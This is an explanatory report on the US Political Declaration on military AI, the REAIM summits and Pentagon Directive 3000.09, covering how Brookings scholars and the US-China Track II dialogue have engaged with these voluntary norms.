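# Brookings security scholars on voluntary norms for military AI: the US Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and Directive 3000.09

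## What do the declaration, the summits and the directive ask of states?

Military artificial intelligence ranges from software that sorts intelligence reports to weapons that find and strike targets on their own. No treaty deals with it specifically, but the general laws of war apply, and since 2023 governments have added written principles. Three efforts dominate the American discussion. In January 2023 the US Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. A month later the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other states may endorse, and revised it that November. The first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) was also held in February 2023, in The Hague. Later summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A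 Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

The declaration and the summit documents are voluntary norms. States that endorse them take on no legal obligation, and nobody inspects or penalises those states afterwards. The directive is an internal order of the US Department of Defense, and the department's staff must follow it. Scholars in the Foreign Policy program of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have written about such voluntary norms mostly in work on other subjects, much of it on relations between the United States and China.

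### The Political Declaration

The two-page *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" take, followed by six things that the endorsing states "will" do. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is titled *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) and is dated 9 November 2023.

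Under the declaration, military AI must comply with international law, particularly international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Under measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to that end. Legal reviews are only an example, so a state could take other appropriate steps and still follow the text.

Under Measure C, senior officials should supervise the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons. Measure G calls for training so that the people who use these systems, or approve their use, understand what the systems can and cannot do well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. Under Measures H and I, a system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and the military should test it rigorously within those uses for as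 long as it is in service. If the system keeps learning after deployment, someone should monitor it to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Measure J calls on states to build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The remaining measures are looser. Military organisations should adopt the principles (A), work to minimise unintended bias (D) and take "appropriate care" (E). Measure F, on transparency, calls for methods, data and documentation that a state's own defense personnel can audit. It does not give other states, including allies, access to them. Separately, one of the six commitments is to release "appropriate information" about how endorsing states carry out the measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, and there is no reporting schedule or body to receive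 the reports.

Much of this wording comes from the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Two of them, "reliable" and "governable", already included well-defined uses, life-cycle testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, in nearly the same words. A state that endorses the declaration is largely agreeing to what the US military already required of itself. That made the declaration easy for Washington to propose, and it may also help explain why some governments saw it as a US project.

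The declaration is broader than American weapons policy in one respect, because its definition of AI includes tasks that stay "purely in the digital realm", such as ranking possible targets on an analyst's screen. But it bans nothing and does not require a person to approve a strike. Its only provision on human control is a general call for accountability within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

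The first version of the declaration, from February 2023, had 12 measures, including one that states should keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November text dropped that measure and does not contain the word "nuclear". A nuclear-armed state that endorsed the revised declaration has agreed to senior oversight and testing for its high-consequence systems, which presumably include nuclear command and control, but it has not specifically promised to keep human control over nuclear use. That principle later appeared in the Seoul summit document of September 2024, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it two months after that.

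The number of endorsing states grew from a few dozen at the November 2023 launch to 58 by late November 2024. China, Russia and India are not among them, so most of the militaries whose conduct worries American planners have not made even the declaration's voluntary commitments.

It is unclear whether the Trump administration stands by the declaration, and the best evidence is indirect. In June 2026 the president signed The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. It rescinds the Biden administration's corresponding memorandum and the guidance attached to it, and it does not mention the declaration. It does keep some of the declaration's substance, calling for AI that is reliable and controllable and for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, the checks made on a system before and during its use). The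 United States was also not among the endorsers at the latest REAIM summit. So the administration has kept several of the practices at home while showing little interest in persuading other states to adopt them, though none of this amounts to a withdrawal from the declaration.

### The REAIM summits

The summits bring together governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, and each has ended with a document that states can endorse. Over time, the documents have become more specific and fewer states have endorsed them.

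| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Outcome document | 39 | no | no |

The Call to Action was a general appeal for responsible use, and it remains the only one of these texts, including the declaration, that both Washington and Beijing have endorsed. The Blueprint for Action described in broad terms how military AI might affect peace and security and why states should use it responsibly. The third summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, had the more practical aim of turning the agreed principles into measures a defense ministry could carry out. According to Just Security's account of the meeting, *Artificial Urgency* (2026), the outcome document recommends robust national policies, military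 doctrine and procurement processes, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

Just Security reports 39 endorsers, though a figure of 35 also circulates. States can add their names after a summit closes, which would explain the difference, but that is a guess. Either figure is a steep fall from 2024, and Russia and Israel are missing from the list, as are the two largest military powers.

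Just Security ties the fall in support to the move towards detailed, action-oriented measures, while noting that no government has officially explained its choice. That is plausible, as states often sign principles more readily than procedures. But it cannot fully explain the absences, because China had already declined the much more general Seoul text. In the case of the United States, the administration as well as the document changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and in January 2026 the new administration's Pentagon had issued an AI strategy built around rapid adoption. The new administration might have declined a vaguer text as well.

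### Directive 3000.09

The directive, by contrast, is 24 pages of definitions, named officials and approval steps. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the version of November 2012. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official Pentagon article, described the core as unchanged. Even the central definition barely changed. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time, and the current version omits the word "human".

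The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The classification depends on who selects the target. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires a missile that steers itself to them, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the targets. If the operator instead sends a munition to search a valley for any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific target group. A weapon that can fire without anyone's consent is still autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

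One weakness of this scheme is that it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what the weapon "is intended" to do. A system that can choose its own targets can therefore count as semi-autonomous if the military plans to use it only against targets that a person has picked. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that only policy prevents some fielded weapons from choosing their own targets, and wants tighter definitions for that reason. Intentions can change much faster than hardware. The directive addresses this on paper by barring commanders from using a weapon outside its exempt category without specific approval.

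The directive's best-known line requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. It cannot mean that a person approves each strike, because the directive also provides for weapons that strike without further intervention. The judgement may come earlier, when a commander decides to launch the weapon in a given area, for a given time, against a given kind of target. The weapon then has to stay within those bounds, so the directive requires it to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further input from the operator.

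Autonomous weapons must also pass a two-stage senior review. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design. They check, among other things, that it leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that plans for realistic testing exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the panel checks results instead of plans. Tests must have shown, for instance, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets change substantially, an approved weapon must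 go through both stages again.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though they still go through ordinary procurement and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting urgent or massed attacks, as long as they fire at materiel and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel;
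- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

The exemptions from senior approval don't cover autonomous weapons that select people as targets, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval requirement for urgent military need.

The directive does not prohibit such a weapon, or any other type. Lawfare calls the belief that it does a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Defense Department. In War on the Rocks, a former official from the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive recalled that many colleagues thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a secret stock of killer robots. The misunderstanding within the Pentagon may have restrained developers more than the directive itself did, and the 2023 reissue was partly an attempt to correct it.

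It is hard to say how often the review has stopped or changed anything. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet reasoned that either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons after the Pentagon reissued the directive. Congress has since included a provision on notification of waivers in the 2026 defense act, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

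An internal rule binds only as far as the institution applies it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. Officials themselves said that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely adhere to the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not show that anyone has bypassed the directive's senior review. It is relevant to the declaration, however, because the declaration's measures closely resemble the Pentagon's own AI principles, and the United States, which wrote those measures, follows such principles unevenly.

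The directive also applies only to the Defense Department, so it places no duty on other governments or other American agencies. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that proposes targets or drafts operational plans for people to approve can therefore fall outside it, although much military AI is now used for such work. The House Armed Services Committee wants to close that gap, and its version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. A Hudson Institute analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

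### The rewrite of 2026

The Defense Department wrote Directive 3000.09 as its own policy, so a president can order the department to rewrite it, as happened on 5 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House memorandum gives the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to issue an update, until 3 September 2026, and requires a review every year after that. The update must be a new text, though some accounts call it a review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

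The order followed a public dispute over the same subject. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the department took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The dispute was about future uses, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to run any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. But if suppliers may not set limits, restrictions on how the military uses their models depend more on the department's own rules.

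The memorandum is unclear about what those rules should become. It criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption, but it also calls for systems that operators can monitor and correct, and it holds commanders accountable at every level. It does not include the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, so the secretary has no explicit instruction to keep or drop that standard.

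Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised the risks of a "compressed" timetable in a letter to the defense secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into friendly fire or civilian harm, and whether the United States could lose access to allied bases because of such incidents. A rushed text would affect these practical worries mainly if it weakened the testing requirements, which the memorandum requires the department to keep rigorous.

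The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. The September deadline has since passed, and as of early December 2026 no revised directive appears to be public. The January 2023 version is the latest available text, and its definitions, human-judgment standard and senior review could all change.

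## What have Brookings scholars said about these instruments directly?

Brookings scholars have said very little about these instruments directly. Only Directive 3000.09 seems to be named in the Foreign Policy program's work on military AI, in a glossary that quotes it without assessment. Colin Kahl, Melanie Sisson, Ryan Hass and Andrew Yeo do not appear to have published an assessment of any of the three. Thomas Wright came closest, with remarks on autonomous weapons in March 2026, but he mentioned none of them. It is less certain that Michael O'Hanlon, Mara Karlin and Caitlin Talmadge have said nothing, since they comment on defense so often that they could well have mentioned the directive in passing.

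The gap is odd because Brookings' AI and National Security workstream, as Brookings describes it, aims both to understand how AI affects security at home and abroad and to develop guidelines for its responsible military use. Those guidelines would cover logistics and command systems as well as lethal weapons, nearly the same scope as the declaration. Anyone drafting new guidelines would normally have to explain what is wrong with the existing ones, and the program's scholars have not yet done so in print.

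### The glossary and its two standards

The glossary came out of the unofficial talks on AI that Brookings holds with Tsinghua University in Beijing. American and Chinese experts wrote separate lists so that each side could see what the other meant by its terms. Brookings (2024) published the American list on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The list takes its definition of an autonomous weapon system word for word from the 2023 directive, and its entry on human judgment quotes the directive's requirement. Its definition of an unmanned combat platform comes from the superseded 2012 version.

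None of this amounts to approval. The compilers used government publications where they could, did not present any of the definitions as authoritative, and expected official policy to supersede them. If the Pentagon changes its definition of an autonomous weapon in the pending rewrite, the glossary's entry will be out of date. The entries on traceable, reliable and governable AI likewise repeat the Pentagon's principles, so they read much like parts of the declaration, but they do not mention it.

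On human involvement, though, the glossary contains a second standard that the directive does not use. "Meaningful human control", in its definition, has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

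The directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" leave more to the commander's discretion, since the judgement can come before the launch.

Suppose an army launches a munition that circles over a stretch of coast for six hours and dives on any air-defense radar of a certain model. The commander has studied the area, found no civilians near the likely radar sites, and set the boundaries and the time limit. The weapon has passed its tests and the senior review. In the fifth hour a radar crew parks beside an apartment block, and the munition attacks.

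This weapon could satisfy the directive, because a person decided where, when and against what to use it, and the weapon stayed within those limits. It could fail the glossary's second component, because nobody knew about this particular radar or the people living next to it when the strike took place. The difference would come mainly from the five hours between the human decision and the strike. If the munition searched for only ten minutes, the commander's information would still be fresh and the two standards would probably give the same result.

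Even for the six-hour weapon, the two standards could lead to different verdicts, but they might not. A lenient reader could say that the operator's "action" was the launch, and that the information was good enough then. A strict Pentagon reviewer could also refuse the weapon under the directive, since people who use autonomous weapons must still follow the law of war, and six hours may be too long to rely on one survey of the area. The glossary does not state which reading its compilers prefer, or how its two standards fit together.

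The compilers may not have seen a conflict, because the second standard came from people who also helped write American policy. The three-part definition is from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, neither of them a Brookings scholar. Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz later wrote the Political Declaration while working at the Pentagon, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*.

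The word "control" is nonetheless politically sensitive. American delegations have repeatedly objected to it in multilateral meetings, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*. The clinic and Human Rights Watch prefer the word because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act of stopping a weapon. They also criticised the Pentagon for deleting several references to "loss of control" from the directive in 2023. The Brookings glossary also defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system.

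Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on the terminology, described the two sides' discussions of meaningful human control at a January 2025 webinar, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Dong said they wanted to look for a shared definition and to learn how different security cultures and perceptions of risk shaped each side's understanding of the term. By Dong's account, the phrase is in the glossary because the two sides needed to discuss it, which does not imply that the American experts want it to replace the directive's standard.

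### Kahl, Hass and Sisson

Kahl's position is unusual because he ran the Pentagon office that produced the current directive. He was under secretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023, and Scharre's guide lists that office as the directive's originating component. The first version of the declaration also appeared during that period. Kahl had left by the time the revised version appeared in November 2023. A Pentagon article carried by the 315th Airlift Wing quotes Sasha Baker, as under secretary, praising the declaration for advancing international norms.

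It is hard to tell how much of the directive reflects Kahl's own views. Horowitz told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, that Kahl had created an office for emerging capabilities to bring together policy work on AI, autonomy, hypersonic weapons and other technologies, partly to speed up adoption. This suggests that Kahl took an interest in the subject, but an under secretary oversees many documents. Kahl is hardly an independent judge of the directive, and any future praise from Kahl would carry less weight for that reason.

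Kahl's writing since then has stayed close to the directive's language. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Kahl (2024) urged the two governments to discuss how AI-enabled systems can keep "appropriate levels of human oversight and judgment", which adds "oversight" to the directive's formula. They also wrote that Washington would need to work with allies and partners to "establish a set of shared principles for managing risks". When the piece came out in April 2024, the declaration was more than a year old and about fifty states had endorsed it. Hass and Kahl may have left it out because they thought it fell short of shared principles, or because they had no room for it in a brief commentary about China, but the text doesn't indicate which.

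*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary by Hass and Graham Webster of Stanford, has a similar gap. It discusses the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI from the November 2023 summit in Britain, but does not mention the Political Declaration, although Vice President Kamala Harris announced its first endorsers at the same summit. The commentary does recommend common expectations about testing before militaries field AI systems, which is also one of the Political Declaration's measures.

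The longest relevant paper is by Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with responses from Kahl and two Tsinghua scholars. It is about how to prevent and contain crises that military AI might cause. Sisson lists "mutual statements" as a possible tool, but neither Sisson nor the three respondents cite the declaration, the summits or the directive.

The focus on China probably explains much of this silence. A scholar looking for what the United States and China might agree on has little reason to discuss a declaration that China has not endorsed. That focus explains less well the silence about the 2023 REAIM Call to Action, which both governments endorsed and which would have been an easy precedent to cite.

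At the January 2025 webinar, a journalist from Breaking Defense asked how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI differ. Jacquelyn Schneider, who is at the Hoover Institution rather than Brookings, answered that the United States had published policies on ethical use and China had not yet done so. Schneider may well have had the directive in mind but did not name it. Hass, who was moderating, did not add to the answer.

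### Wright on the Anthropic dispute

Wright, a senior fellow at Brookings' Talbott Center and a former National Security Council official, spoke about autonomous weapons during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The dispute was over the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. In *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) calls the designation an unprecedented move against an American company.

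Wright's comments came a week later, on a panel after a talk by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. According to the transcript of Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), Wright saw Anthropic's objection about surveillance as a matter of principle, and its objection about weapons as a practical one, because the company did not yet understand or trust its own models well enough. The second point matches earlier comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are too unreliable to power them.

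Wright shared the practical worry, saying it would be "quite dangerous" to put such models in a weapon that nobody could stop once it was in motion. The concern here was a system with no human "on the loop", meaning nobody able to watch it and intervene, so Wright was asking for less than a rule that a person must approve each strike. The declaration contains a similar safeguard, calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Wright did not make that connection, or address the obvious question about the directive in March 2026, which was whether its testing and senior review would be enough to keep an unreliable model out of a weapon.

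On the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Wright accepted that companies should not decide defense policy. But he argued that the Pentagon could have moved gradually to other suppliers, and that it had instead placed more restrictions on Anthropic than on any Chinese AI company.

Wright called the chances of global governance of AI, or even of more modest cooperation, "incredibly small", arguing that neither the Trump administration nor China nor Russia was interested and that no government would want verification or enforcement. Wright recalled that the Biden administration had got "one thing done with the Chinese", the understanding on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons, and saw some hope for similar narrow deals on biological or cyber threats. These remarks are the closest thing to a Brookings assessment of efforts like REAIM, but they address the political climate and not whether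 the existing texts are well designed.

Other speakers at the event, who were not from the Foreign Policy program, said more about human control. Kelly, a guest, wanted a person in the loop wherever possible, with exceptions when speed is essential, and wanted Congress to address the matter in the next defense bill. Kelly recalled that in the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft sometimes fired anti-radar missiles before the Iraqis had switched their radars on, so the missiles had to find their targets later. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI and emerging technology initiative, said that one company's safety policy had been serving as a de facto rule of engagement for the military. Neither mentioned the directive.

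### Work that is easy to credit to Brookings

Brookings has one institutional link to REAIM, through the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the 2023 summit, and the commission published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025). It first met in person in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2024, around the NATO summit. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2024) thanked Brookings, as a partner, for making the meeting possible, and reported that Brookings experts were among those invited to a symposium the next day. Helping with the meeting does not mean that Brookings endorsed the summit documents or the commission's later advice. It remains unclear whether any Brookings scholar was a commissioner.

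Two essays on the declaration cause more confusion because Lawfare ran both under the line "in cooperation with Brookings", which describes a publishing partnership. Neither is by a Brookings scholar, though the two institutions share some people, such as Scott Anderson, a Brookings fellow in Governance Studies and Lawfare's general counsel. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, called the declaration a good start that needed work with allies. The version of the essay on the website of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, warns that the declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort (CNAS, 2023).

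The other essay, *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024), is by a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kahn praised the declaration as the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI, meaning a step that helps rival militaries avoid misreading each other. Kahn also called it only a beginning, arguing that the endorsing states still needed a way to measure progress and that nuclear powers needed a separate commitment to replace the dropped provision on nuclear weapons. Kahn thought Washington had missed an opportunity to press other states earlier to adopt policies like Directive 3000.09. The essay is easy to misattribute to Brookings because its assessment resembles what one might expect from scholars there.

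The 2019 Brookings post *It's time to start thinking about governance of autonomous weapons* argues that a total ban would be hard to enforce and proposes regulation in five areas instead: transparency about performance, human decision-making, trained personnel, technology transfer and cybersecurity. It calls for "human-in-the-loop" systems but defines this as allowing people to intervene when something fails, which is a weaker requirement than approving every strike. The post predates the declaration and the summits, and it does not discuss the 2012 directive, which was in force at the time. It is also unconfirmed whether the post came from the Foreign Policy program, so it is weak evidence of what the program's scholars think.

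## Should agreement start with China or with a coalition of the willing?

Washington wrote the Political Declaration, collected endorsements from states that already agreed with it, and hoped others would join later. Brookings put most of its effort into talks with China, on the theory that whatever the two leading AI powers could accept would spread to other countries.

Talks with China and a coalition of the willing can proceed at the same time, and Hass and Kahl wanted both in their April 2024 Brookings commentary. The coalition has produced a broad text without China, while the talks with China have led to one sentence about nuclear weapons and, in November 2026, a loosely worded understanding about other military uses of AI.

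### The dialogue with Tsinghua

The Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts, some of them former officials) began in October 2019. It grew out of a conversation at a Tsinghua forum that July, according to the transcript of the Brookings webinar of January 2025. The teams had held 11 rounds by the time of the webinar, and 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They met in third countries, moved online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue while at Brookings and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, thought this privacy helped the two sides trust each other.

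Before the early rounds, each side wrote private memos for the other. Meserole thought the memos on how AI fails were among the most useful. Suppose American officers believe the Chinese military doesn't know how badly target-recognition software can perform in unfamiliar weather. They will expect China to field such software early, and will be tempted to skip tests to keep up. Chinese officers may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands the fault removes this reason to rush, though a military that knows about a fault may still field the system to get ahead.

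The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, started with short hypotheticals and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The scenarios included the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-generated disinformation, and the link between AI and nuclear use. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which let the players discuss how to contain it without defending their own government. Lu Chuanying, who played on the Chinese side, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. That is mildly encouraging, though the scholars were under much less pressure than officers would be in a real crisis.

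By April 2024 Hass and Kahl could report several shared understandings. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and keeping civilian harm proportionate. They should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and remain responsible for it. The first two points overlap heavily with the declaration, so Chinese experts had accepted much of the substance of a text that their government has not endorsed. Beijing may therefore object more to who wrote the declaration than to its content, though the experts did not speak for Beijing.

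The dialogue is limited because it is between experts rather than governments. R. David Edelman of MIT, a nonresident Brookings fellow who takes part in it, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. That lets experts try out ideas, but it also means that no government has promised anything. At the 2025 webinar, Schneider mentioned the lack of published Chinese policies. Without them, the Americans could not check their counterparts' views against an official text. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua added that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder, and called the progress limited to some degree.

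### Do norms spread outward from two rivals?

Meserole argues for starting with China by pointing to the history of nuclear weapons. Norms against their spread, Meserole said, "happened at the bilateral level first and then percolated out". If the United States and China could agree on something about AI, other states might adopt it in the same way.

History partly supports this argument. American and Soviet negotiators settled most of the text of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, but Ireland had been pressing the idea at the United Nations since 1958. Kahn's Cold War examples are also mixed. The hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement were deals between Washington and Moscow, while advance notice of large troop movements came from the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed. Kahn argues that these measures worked because each dealt with a different part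 of the same problem, and that who agreed to them first mattered less.

The nuclear analogy is also weaker because AI is easier to acquire. Few states could build a bomb in the 1960s, so an agreement between the superpowers covered most of the danger. Kahn expects military AI to reach many states and armed groups quickly, because so much of it starts as commercial technology. An agreement between the US and China would not bind other armies using similar software. Edelman accepts that no state has a monopoly on AI, but still expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront, since international organisations are slow and these two countries have the most to lose.

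The best test so far is the principle that humans should control nuclear weapons. Judging by published documents, it spread in the opposite direction from the one Meserole described. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the first version of the declaration and the Seoul summit document all contained it before Biden and Xi affirmed it. The experts had discussed the idea privately before then, so the publication dates don't establish who influenced whom. But the talks with China seem more to have brought Beijing into a norm that other states already held than to have created it.

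### From the roadmap to the Biden-Xi statement

In their January 2024 Brookings roadmap for official talks, Hass and Webster wrote that renouncing military AI was "unachievable" because the US and Chinese militaries already had it in aircraft autopilots, targeting systems and intelligence analysis. They recommended that the two governments seek the shared testing standards and aim for an early win by agreeing that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. They warned that bringing in export controls or Chinese domestic surveillance could reduce the talks to a "ritual airing of grievances".

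The first official meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, came close to that. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours and stressed a shared wish to prevent a computer from triggering nuclear war. Afterwards, Washington complained publicly about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*).

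One explanation is that the delegations were mismatched. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. The contrast may have been less sharp, since a White House aide and a State Department official led the American team. Hass instead blames poor preparation, which better-matched delegations would not have fixed. In the July 2026 podcast, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve.

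The Geneva meeting is also awkward for Brookings, because the officials arrived with different agendas after nearly five years of Track II talks between experts. A commentary in Tech Policy Press credits those talks with helping to prepare the meeting. The governments did not hold another round under Biden, and Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, counts the earlier official dialogues as failures.

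Even so, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi took up one of the roadmap's suggestions. At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment covers the decision itself but not the systems that inform it. For example, software combining radar and satellite data could wrongly report forty incoming missiles to a president who has twelve minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, as the two leaders promised, but would base it on the software's error.

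The clause dropped from the declaration was broader. As Depp quotes it, states should keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. That would at least have raised the question of whether the commitment covered the warning software. Washington therefore got China to agree to a narrower commitment than the one it had first offered to everyone.

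Commentators sometimes overstate the Lima statement. In *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim of Brookings describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems, which goes further than the quoted words. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and would instead have the two sides break nuclear operations into steps and look for acceptable limits at each one.

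It is hard to judge how much credit the dialogue deserves. Kahl claims only that the experts found they agreed on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Edelman, writing in the same collection as Kim, goes further, recalling that about five years earlier serious defense officials in both capitals suspected the other side of putting AI on or near the nuclear button, and presenting the unofficial talks as part of what dispelled the myth. But Edelman also credits risky official diplomacy, and Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), mention only "a year of grinding diplomacy". The dialogue probably made the principle easier for officials to adopt, but saying more would require access to both governments' records.

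MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either side gave anything up. They think each government already wanted humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated when and where to announce it. Such a statement can still be useful if officials who feared the opposite believe it and are reassured. But neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command software, and even if it could, an engineer could change the code afterward. Kim writes that implementation and verification will matter "far more than rhetoric". Stokes and Remler point to China's poor record on earlier promises, such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. There is no public evidence that either side has broken the Lima commitment, but a violation could not be detected from public information.

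### The case for the coalition

Depp, writing in April 2023, wanted to start with NATO, Australia and Japan, whose armed forces already work closely with the American military. Depp considered the declaration's broad wording a strength, because many countries could accept it easily. Depp thought waiting for a treaty was worse, since the United States, Russia and China had all obstructed negotiations on one. Depp mainly objected that the United States launched a supposedly multilateral text as its only signatory, while many states signed the less substantial Call to Action at the same conference.

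Washington broadened support for the Political Declaration fairly quickly. By January 2024, Kahn counted 49 endorsers from all five of the United Nations' regional groups, including Singapore, a leading developer of AI, and Malawi, which hoped to use AI to speed up its digitalisation. This breadth matters if military AI spreads as Kahn expects, because a state that accepts testing and training standards before it buys AI weapons won't have to add them later. Kahn's recommended additions included Track II talks on how to evaluate machine learning.

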